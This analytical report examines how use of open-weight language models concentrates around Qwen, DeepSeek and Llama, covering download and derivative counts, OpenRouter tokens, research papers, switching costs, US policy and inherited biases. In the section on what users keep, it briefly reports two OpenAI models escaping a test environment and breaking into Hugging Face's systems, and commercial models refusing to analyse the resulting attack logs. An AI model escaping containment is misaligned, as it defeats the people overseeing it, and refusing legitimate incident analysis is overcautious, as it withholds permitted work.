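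Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90%. Most of these downloads were of small models that classify text or turn it into numbers, such as Google's BERT. Longpre and colleagues put the HHI in 2021 at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, on the scale from 0 to 1. These figures are probably swapped. An HHI can't exceed the largest share, so 0.6 would require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads. The United States had more than 60%, so the HHI for countries must have been at least 0.36.

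From late 2022 to early 2024, downloads became less concentrated. After the release of Stable Diffusion, models of its type rose from less than 1% of downloads to 20%. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20% of downloads to more than 50%, even with downloads of derivatives credited to the developer of the base model. The shift therefore wasn't only due to hobbyists republishing a few companies' work.

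Concentration started to rise again in 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. Downloads are counted under the account that uploaded the model, which helps explain why Qwen's share looks small. Three accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models had more than 22% between them, including some downloads of Qwen conversions.

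Even after this rise, no single uploader dominated. The ten largest had 53.4% of downloads, and their shares imply an HHI between 460 and 570 for all uploaders, which is what roughly 20 uploaders with equal shares would produce. The much higher figures for Qwen elsewhere come from counting only language models, crediting derivatives to their base model, and using more recent data.

Estimates of China's share of downloads also differ mostly because of definitions. Longpre and colleagues give it as 17.1%, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%, while Hugging Face gives 41% in its spring report. Longpre and colleagues count unaffiliated users and international online groups separately, and these categories together have 57.6% of downloads. If we count only the countries listed, China's share is also 41% in their data.

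### Language models and their derivatives

*The ATOM Report* covers a narrower group, about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the models used for search, which can be downloaded a huge number of times without much influencing how people build new language models. Its data runs from November 2023 to March 2026.

By March 2026, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. The regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, so Qwen's share was about 46%. Elsewhere, the same work gives a total of over 3 billion, which would make the share about 31%. Qwen's lead was growing quickly. In February 2026 it had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight developers combined, although Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month.

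New derivatives were even more concentrated. The count excludes conversions for local use, such as GGUF files, so it mostly covers models that people trained or adapted. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta had 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had 69% in February 2026, when Meta's share was down to 11%. Those two February shares alone give an HHI of almost 4,900, about the same as a market split equally between two competitors. But the February peak coincided with the release of Qwen3.5. From May 2025 onwards, Qwen's share was usually 40% or more.

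"Qwen" is a family of many separately released models, so these figures don't mean that half of all users depend on the same weights. In May 2026 the most-downloaded models were:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175.0 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 108.0 million |

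Even the first of these had only about a tenth of all downloads in the sample, so a flaw in one model would affect far fewer people than a decision by Alibaba to stop publishing Qwen models.

All five models are small, and Qwen's lead depends on small models. Qwen had 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Among models with more than 250 billion, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads, and its R1 was the most downloaded, at 24.8 million.

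Small models are easy to run and popular in automated tests, so raw totals favour their developers. *The ATOM Report* therefore also compares each model with others of similar size and age, using a score called the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = the model's downloads after t days / the tenth-highest count in its size class after t days

For example, the tenth-highest download count after 60 days for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was 1.5 million, so Qwen3.5-4B's score of 4.09 means it had about 6.1 million downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did far better for its size, with a score of 20.31 after 180 days. That makes American models look stronger than the totals do, but the score also depends on the competition. gpt-oss-120b had little competition among models with 100 to 250 billion weights. It had 37.8 million downloads in May, and the runner-up had 6.1 million.

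### What the latest Hugging Face figures show

According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as 华尔街见闻 describes it, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977, close to the maximum of 1. But 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories, and if they all had equal downloads, the HHI would be only about 0.2 out of 10,000. The figure therefore mainly shows that most repositories are rarely downloaded, not that a few models dominate.

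In its spring report, Hugging Face states that the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, have 49.6% of downloads. This is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for their sample of 2,875 models that reached the top 200 in any week. The top 200 models overall would have a smaller share.

In the summer report, models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. These totals include years of downloads of BERT and similar models, which are still very popular. In The Stochastic Parrot's September 2026 count for models other than language models, nreimers, an individual's account, came first with 258 million downloads. Google had 199 million, and BAAI, a Chinese research institute known for text-search models, had 168 million.

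The typical download is of a small model. Longpre and colleagues found that the median size of a downloaded model rose only from 326 million weights in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion. The mean is much higher because a small number of downloads are of enormous models.

Most of the American models with more than 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were derivatives of Chinese models. The exceptions included Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The count includes quantized copies, format conversions such as AMD's, and versions adapted to particular chips. It is good evidence that American companies want to run these Chinese models, but it doesn't show that most American developers of large models start their training from Chinese weights.

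### How many derivatives does Qwen have?

Hugging Face has published several different counts:

| Published | Number of Qwen derivatives | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | More than 113,000 | Derivative models |
| March 2026 | More than 200,000 | All models with a Qwen tag |
| Summer 2026 | 151,448 | Derivative models |
| November 2026 | More than 170,000 | Derivative models |

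The three counts of derivatives are consistent if we allow for growth. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, going from 113,000 to 151,448 would take about six or seven months, so the March figure probably comes from data collected in January. Another three or four months at the same rate gives 168,000 to 177,000, which matches 凤凰网's figure from the autumn report.

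The count of more than 200,000 uses a looser definition. A Qwen tag can indicate only a model's architecture, so this count probably includes Qwen's own releases and models whose publishers never filled in the "base_model" field. Because many publishers leave that field empty, the stricter counts are almost certainly too low.

A figure of 300,000, attributed to Alibaba, is well above all of these. It may use the looser definition or include models outside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that Alibaba also publishes Qwen on its own platform, ModelScope. We can't compare the 300,000 figure with the counts in the table without knowing what it covers.

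For comparison, the summer report lists 82,506 derivatives for Google, and its ratios imply about 58,000 for all of Meta's models, including 32,000 for Llama. The report counts Unsloth as a separate source, so a fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may count towards Unsloth's total instead of Qwen's. That would be another reason to treat Qwen's figure as a minimum.

Derivative counts also weight an experiment with no users the same as a popular model. In late 2026, Qwen derivatives made up only about 5% of all public models on the hub, because most models there have another base or don't name one.

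### What download counts miss and inflate

Hugging Face's public download counts include any request for a model's files, even if nobody then uses the model, so they don't measure how many users it has. If a programmer's automated tests fetched a small Qwen model 50 times a day, they would add 1,500 downloads a month. A hosting company would add only one download if it fetched Kimi K3 once, kept the files on its own servers and answered requests from a million customers.

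Repeated automated requests therefore inflate the counts, especially for small models and for old ones that appear in many programs' default settings. The public counter lacks the daily limit per user that Longpre and colleagues applied, which probably makes a large difference. Their data contained 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of model over five years, while The Stochastic Parrot's figures imply about 890 million downloads of language models alone in September 2026. Some of that difference is real growth, but the two totals also measure different things.

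Other use never appears in the counts. Companies often copy a model to their own servers once and then distribute it internally, and cloud companies do the same for their customers. Many users in China download from ModelScope. Private derivatives like Cursor's Composer 2 leave almost no trace.

The time period also matters. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Alibaba puts Qwen downloads at more than 3 billion, while Hugging Face's statistics show 2.045 billion for 2026. Both figures can be right if Alibaba's includes earlier years or other platforms.

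*The ATOM Report* acknowledges most of these problems but concludes that all the available usage data correlates strongly with downloads and shows the same trends. That is true of the shift from American to Chinese models, but the OpenRouter figures show that it is much less true of individual developers.

### Which models do OpenRouter's customers use?

OpenRouter records how many tokens each model processes for its customers, which is a more direct measure of use than downloads. *The ATOM Report* has monthly data on the ten most-used open models there. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August. (Zero here means that no Meta model was in the top ten.)

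DeepSeek, not Qwen, led on this measure, with 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. The phone maker Xiaomi came second in January with 27.2%, thanks to a model that it had released only the month before and that had accounted for very few downloads. In July 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to 龙. Hugging Face's autumn report cites OpenRouter data in which the newest DeepSeek and GLM models together handled about a fifth of the requests it considered.

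Model size may help explain Qwen's absence. People pay a host mainly for models that are too large to run themselves, and most Qwen downloads are of small models. Qwen's use is also spread over many models, so a top-ten list undercounts it. The ranking is limited as a measure of wider use, because OpenRouter's customers are a small and unusual group and large companies often buy directly from a cloud provider. A few customers with agents running all day can also use more tokens than thousands of people asking occasional questions.

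Use on OpenRouter became less concentrated among developers between June 2025 and January 2026, while Qwen was increasing its lead in downloads and derivatives. DeepSeek's share in June 2025 implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 5,700, and by January 2026 the index was between 1,700 and 2,700.

### Which models do researchers use?

Research papers provide a measure of use that automated downloads can't inflate. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Dunivin trained programs to check whether each name referred to a model and whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. Another program removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. The filtering left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

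Papers that used only one model family are the most useful evidence because their researchers had to choose one, whereas a paper that compares ten models may include Qwen only because reviewers expect it. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of those, half used Qwen, about a fifth used Llama and 7% used DeepSeek. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of between 2,900 and 3,200 for open-weight families.

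OpenAI's GPT models still accounted for 44.2% of papers that used a single model family, about the same as all open-weight models combined. The autumn report found that far more papers at leading AI conferences used only open models than used only closed ones. The two findings are compatible because researchers at those conferences often need to inspect or retrain a model, while Dunivin's sample covers all of science, where many people just need a tool to sort or summarise text.

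Qwen's lead also depends on where the researchers work. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no observed link to China. The shares using other open-weight models were 15.0% and 18.5%, so papers with no observed link to China used them twice as often as Chinese ones. There may be a similar split in downloads and tokens, but the published figures don't separate users by country.

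### Which conclusions hold on every measure?

The table compares the most recent figures for language models. The HHI values are minimums, calculated from the shares that the sources give.

| Measure | Period | Leader | Leader's share | Minimum HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, credited to the original developer | September 2026 | Qwen | 51% | 2,600 |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | 4,900 |
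| Tokens for the top ten open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% | 1,700 |
| Single-family papers that used open-weight models | January to June 2026 | Qwen | 50% | 2,900 |

The two leading developers account for more than half of use on all four measures. This is strong evidence that use of open-weight language models is concentrated, because the measures have different weaknesses. For instance, automated tests can inflate download counts, but they can't affect which model a researcher names in a paper.

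Chinese developers also lead on every measure, with 60.5% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers and around 70% of new derivatives and OpenRouter tokens. Dunivin's results show that an overall lead need not hold in every country.

Use of Meta's Llama also fell in every measure, but by very different amounts. Meta's share of downloads fell from 30% to 5%, and it dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. In single-family papers, Llama's share fell only from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. This drop may be smaller because researchers keep using an older model to compare new results with earlier ones, and because a paper can appear long after its experiments.

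Whether two common claims are true depends on how use is measured. Qwen is the most-used open model family by downloads, derivatives and papers, but not on OpenRouter. Downloads and derivatives also support the claim that use is becoming more concentrated, but OpenRouter's tokens became much less concentrated between June 2025 and January 2026, as customers moved from DeepSeek to several of its Chinese competitors.

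## Why does use gather around a few base models, and how easily does it move?

People choose a base model partly because it works well and fits on their hardware. They also choose it because many others use it, which means that common software already runs it and someone has worked out how to fine-tune it. These advantages of being widely used could keep a model in the lead after a better one appears. The shift from Llama to Qwen is the best test so far of how strong those advantages are.

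### Quality, sizes and licences

*The ATOM Report* argues that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users pick the best open model by default. The timing only partly fits this explanation. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, thanks to DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen's rise among derivatives had already started in September, with the release of Qwen2.5.

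Many popular models are also old. None of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026 came out that year, and 13 dated from 2022, 华尔街见闻 reported from the hub's summer edition. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in that period but only 5,156 likes, or about 300,000 downloads per like, compared with about 60 for Kimi K3. Automated downloads exaggerate the difference, but people do seem to admire new models while they keep using old ones in their software.

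The evidence is stronger that offering a full range of sizes attracts users. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had a total of 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The analyst firm theCUBE Research argues that a range of sizes gives a developer more lasting control than a single frontier model, because users can move from a small local model to a large hosted one within the same family. But a range of sizes isn't enough, since Google's Gemma also comes in several sizes and its adoption stagnated while Qwen's grew.

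Permissive licences probably help too. Among models with more than 20 billion weights published in the first seven months of 2026, 81% of the Chinese ones had an Apache or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones. However, Llama's share of new derivatives reached 44% even though its licence restricts use. Licences may matter less to the hobbyists who make most public derivatives than to companies' lawyers.

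### Advantages that grow with use

Contributors to programs like llama.cpp have more reason to add support for a new architecture quickly if it belongs to a family with many users. This probably favours the leading family, but the effect is hard to measure because popular models get support first, and that support makes them more popular.

A published recipe can be a developer's full training data and code, which the Allen Institute for AI releases for Olmo, or a user's instructions for fine-tuning a particular base model. Releasing data and code attracts few users. The institute had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen gained more than 600 million in six months of that period without publishing its data. Fine-tuning instructions save other users some trial and error and may help Qwen more, although Lambert complains of a general lack of good recipes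 for adapting models to specialised tasks.

Researchers also benefit from using the same base model as others because it makes their results easier to compare. If someone tests a new training method on Qwen, they can compare the results with earlier papers on Qwen, and readers can tell that the method made the difference rather than the base. This can slow a change of base, but researchers still moved from Llama to Qwen.

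Adapters also favour established bases, because each works only with the model it was trained on. Every public adapter for Llama makes Llama, but not Qwen, slightly more useful. This effect is limited because anyone who still has the training data can make a similar adapter for another base.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this in a 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's benefit from a technology is a fixed amount, which depends on their preference, plus an amount that grows with the number of people who have already adopted that technology.

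Suppose that people who prefer technology A get 10 points of benefit from A and 8 from technology B, and that each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 points to its benefit. If B is more than 20 users ahead, its extra users add more than 2 points, so even people who prefer A choose B, and everyone chooses B from then on. If people who prefer B get 10 points from B and 8 from A, the same happens with A once it is more than 20 users ahead.

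While the lead is small, it goes up and down at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Eventually it crosses one of the two limits. Nobody can predict which technology will win, and the winner may not be the one that would have served people better in the long run.

A simpler rule shows how much the strength of increasing returns matters. Suppose that the chance of a newcomer choosing a model is proportional to its number of users raised to a power p. If there are two models and the leader has a share s of users, its share of newcomers is

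sᵖ / (sᵖ + (1 − s)ᵖ)

For a leader with 60% of users, this gives:

| Power | Leader's share of newcomers | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | It shrinks |
| 1 | 60% | It stays the same on average |
| 2 | 69% | It grows towards 100% |

With a power of 2, the leader would have about 68% of all users by the time their number had doubled.

We can add quality to the rule by multiplying each model's term by a number for its appeal. If the power is 1, a challenger with 1% of users gains share when it is even slightly more appealing than the leader. If the power is 2, it needs 99 times the leader's appeal to keep its 1%.

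### The shift from Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral has 57% of new derivatives |
| January 2024 | Qwen has 1% of new derivatives |
| April and July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Meta's share of new derivatives peaks at 44% |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5 |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 and Alibaba releases Qwen3 |
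| May 2025 | Qwen's share of new derivatives settles at 40% or more |
| August 2025 | Meta is no longer in OpenRouter's top ten, after having 37.4% of tokens in January |
| September 2025 | Qwen passes Llama in total downloads, with 325.4 million to 323.7 million |
| February 2026 | Qwen has 69% of new derivatives and Meta has 11% |

(The work also says that Qwen became the leading base as early as June 2024, but it attributes that month's spike mostly to spam.)

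Qwen's rise from 1% is hard to reconcile with a power of 2. It is compatible with a power of 1, or with no increasing returns. This test is rough, because new derivatives are not the same as users, and Qwen may have started with a much larger share among Chinese developers. Increasing returns within that group could have helped it grow before it spread elsewhere.

A challenger can overtake quickly in a fast-growing market even if nobody switches, so the shift doesn't show that existing users moved. Total downloads of the models in the sample rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, which means about five-sixths of the downloads took place in that one year. Most of them probably came from new users or new projects.

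Many Llama users evidently stayed. In the six months after Qwen overtook it, Llama gained another 152 million downloads, while Qwen gained 617 million. In May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still the most-downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights, almost two years after its release. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's models had 227 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 by the time of the summer edition. That was about a ninth of Qwen's total, but a lot for a company that had released few open models in over a year. Lambert's explanation is that many people set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it.

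### What does it take to switch?

For a hosting company's customers, switching models can be as simple as changing the name in a request, which helps explain why Meta's share on OpenRouter collapsed within seven months. According to Mozilla, Google received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026.

Someone with their own derivative of Llama has more to redo when switching to Qwen. They have to fine-tune Qwen on the same data, quantize the result if they need a smaller copy, adjust their prompts and conversation format, and check that the new model does the job as well as the old one. They can keep the training data, test questions and most of the surrounding software.

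When a firm changes base models, testing the new adapters usually costs more than training them. Suppose it has 20 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and wants to move to Qwen3-8B. Retraining them all costs $440, at the earlier estimate of $22 for a small job on Tinker. If testing each one takes a day of staff time at $400, that adds $8,000. The firm will probably switch if the new model solves a real problem, but not for a slightly better benchmark score. If it has deleted the original training data, for example to protect customers' privacy, it also has to collect new examples or generate them with the old model.

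In Mozilla's developer survey, 24% of about 1,400 developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models, 18% named evaluating or comparing models, and 18% named fine-tuning or customising them. The survey asked about open models in general, so it doesn't show how many of these developers had tried to switch base models.

### Is the lead contestable?

Economists call a market contestable if rivals can enter easily enough to keep even a dominant supplier in check. Open models seem to fit this description. The lead in new derivatives passed from Mistral to Meta within months and then to Qwen. OpenAI released its first gpt-oss models in August 2025, and by spring 2026 they had more monthly downloads than Mistral's entire catalogue. In Arthur's basic model, each person chooses once and the technologies have fixed merits. But AI developers release new models every few months,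 and each release gives users a reason to reconsider.

But dependence on the leader can persist when the leader changes. Qwen's peak share of new derivatives was higher than Mistral's or Meta's had been. Competition may increase concentration, because few people have time to test every release. Lambert says a typical model is less likely each month to be tried even once.

I think both cases are right. A leader can lose its place, but most new derivatives tend to depend on two or three developers at any given time. Qwen may not fall as quickly as Mistral did, since its share of downloads was still growing in September 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that overtaking Qwen in overall adoption during 2026 looked impossible. In mid-2026, Interconnects forecast that American models would slowly regain ground from early 2027, helped by Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's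 Nemotron and Arcee AI's models.

### When a supplier changes course

A developer can stop publishing models for reasons unrelated to their popularity. After Llama 4, Meta released few open models and developed closed ones. It returned to open releases sixteen months later, on 10 August 2026, with Muse Glimmer. This model has 30 billion weights, which makes it small enough to run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release more open models soon.

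On 15 October, Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model to date (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

Muse Glimmer has almost four times as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, so it needs more memory and can't use that model's adapters. Llama users who move to Muse have to retrain and test everything, just as they would if they moved to Qwen. Users therefore have little reason to wait for a supplier to return after it has left.

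A developer can also keep publishing some models while withholding others. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had launched Qwen3-Max as a closed model too. Withholding the flagship directly affects few current users, since most Qwen downloads are of small models. Alibaba can also use a closed flagship to train better small models through distillation. The decision most hurts people who want to run or adapt the best Qwen model themselves.

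If Alibaba stopped publishing small models as well, the effect would be much wider, but substitutes exist. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish models that run on a single graphics card, and training a new model of that size takes a few million dollars of computing. Very large models have fewer suppliers and cost much more to train, so one company's decision to stop publishing them could hurt their users more.

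### The US chip rule and Moonshot

Governments can interrupt supply too. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier rules limited shipments of such chips to China. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around those limits by renting computers in other countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

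Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The actual delay depends on whether the US government grants licences and how it interprets "significant".

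A longer interval between releases would leave Moonshot's models further behind for much of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models, by Raschka's measure, when Moonshot released its weights. If every new Kimi starts 64 days behind and the lag then grows by one day each day, the average lag is about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with a release every twelve. This assumes that the longer wait doesn't affect how good each new model is. Less computing power could also make the models weaker.

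Chinese labs may also find distillation harder. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the reasoning others could extract from its models by 90% to 99% (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). According to Interconnects, such measures probably won't decide the balance between open and closed models, because distillation helps Chinese labs but doesn't fully explain their results.

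### The US debate over restricting open models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived a debate about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models. White House officials said that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

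Much of the American technology industry objected. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than twenty other organisations signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Google, xAI and Anthropic didn't sign, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. A group of nearly 200 startups wrote separately to oppose limits on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to Zhang's *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

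In August the White House told AI companies about a voluntary plan for testing advanced models before release. 观察者网, citing Bloomberg, reported that the plan left out Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua, also citing American media, reported that it left out American ones and covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, so both reports can be right. Open-weight models could still come under review later if their capabilities improve enough.

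In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Congress is still considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models and software built on them. If the bill passed, a company selling a product based on Qwen could lose its federal customers, even if it had trained the derivative itself.

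Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply only to the Defense Department, but it defines derivatives more broadly. Zhou reports that it covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. On that description, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B could be off limits because DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers, even though its weights come from Llama. The provision might also raise questions about Thinking Machines' Inkling, an American model whose training included data from Kimi K2.5. Neither measure was law in mid-October.

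*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) points out that a general ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy weights that are already public. Interconnects argues that bans on open models are impossible to implement, since another country could always train and publish a strong one. These arguments are more convincing for individuals than for companies. A hobbyist can quietly keep using a banned model, but a hosting company or defence contractor has auditors and could lose customers and contracts. Cursor, for example, told Congress that it would explore phasing out Chinese models even though no law required it to.

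### What users keep and what they lose

When a supplier stops publishing models, anyone who has already downloaded the weights can still run them, along with their own adapters and fine-tunes. API customers have no copy to run if they lose access. In the summer of 2026, for example, the United States briefly banned overseas access to Claude Fable 5, as Zhang mentions.

Having a model's weights can also help when a closed model refuses a request. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial American models refused because the records contained attack code. Hugging Face used its own copy of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*.

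When a developer stops working on a model, users get no better successor, no corrected version if someone finds a flaw, and no help with problems. Hosting companies may drop the model, and volunteers may stop testing new software with it. Users can fix only some faults themselves by fine-tuning.

How soon a model's owner needs to switch to a new base depends on the model's job. A model that reads invoices well today will probably still read them well in three years, so its owner has time to find a replacement. A company that sells a coding agent competes with products built on newer models and may need a new base within months. Both can make switching easier by keeping their training data and test questions, which work with any base.

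## What do derivatives inherit from their base model?

A derivative starts with its base model's weights, so it behaves exactly like the base until someone changes them. Quantization changes each weight only slightly, and most fine-tuning covers a narrow subject, so a derivative usually keeps most of its base's knowledge, errors and refusals. But some traits that look inherited come from the new training data or from a teacher model.

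### Knowledge and languages

A small fine-tune can teach a model a task or a format, but it uses too little text to fill a large gap in knowledge. Further pretraining for SEA-LION, the Southeast Asian version of Llama, used 200 billion tokens, 4,000 times as many as a 50-million-token fine-tune.

The base model also affects how well further training in a language works. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned several models to judge whether Bengali text was positive or negative. A base model that specialised in Bengali changed more readily than mBERT, a general multilingual model.

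A derivative sometimes answers in its base model's own language, even when prompted in another. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When they asked it several times in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it once answered in Chinese.

### Which biases come from pretraining?

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through each stage of its training. They used 4,442 questions with no right answer, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They asked each question 30 times, then put it in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They scored each bias with

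depth = direct rate × reframed rate

The direct rate is how often the model gives its most common answer to the plain question, and the reframed rate is how often it gives that same answer in the everyday situations. After its first fine-tuning, Olmo named the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of reframed ones, a depth of 0.93. Asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of direct answers but 13% of reframed ones, a depth of 0.09. Vo and colleagues counted a bias if the direct rate was above 65%, and called it deep if the depth was above 0.40 and shallow otherwise.

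| Stage of training | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After the first fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Finished model | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep bias was therefore present before fine-tuning, while shallow bias grew at every stage. The fine-tuned model's deepest biases matched the pretrained model's top answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its shallowest. Some of these matches may not be inherited, because the monarch is such an obvious choice that a model could learn it at any stage.

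Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are also harder to remove. When they trained the model further to give more varied answers, deep bias fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3, but deep bias was rarer to begin with. Relative to the rates in the table, both fell by about two-fifths, so this experiment gives the conclusion little support.

A derivative's social biases can depend heavily on how its developers fine-tune the base. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compared two fine-tunes of E5-Base, a model that turns text into numbers for matching people with jobs. Across 28 professions, one fine-tune changed the average gender-bias score by −0.012, which is too small to distinguish from no change, and the other changed it by −0.177. In the Bengali study, some datasets produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality whichever base the researchers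 used.

Other biases first appear after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether hints in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, changed a model's answer. The pretrained models, except Qwen, almost never followed the hints, but the chat versions often did. A model fine-tuned from a chat version may therefore inherit a bias that the pretrained version doesn't have.

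Comparing one base with one derivative can also mislead, because chance affects training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned the same OLMo model three times with different random seeds. The three resulting models scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, although scores for most other biases varied much less.

### Political content in models built on Chinese bases

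Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, and the other models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that Chinese developers restrict certain topics deliberately.

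Much of this restriction seems to be added after pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The resulting model matched the chat version on other subjects but differed sharply from it on sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure found no such difference in Llama 2. A developer who starts from the pretrained version of Qwen may therefore avoid some of this restriction, but many people start from the chat version because it already follows instructions.

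Starting earlier wouldn't remove everything, because pretraining data can be politically slanted too. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state media in the training data.

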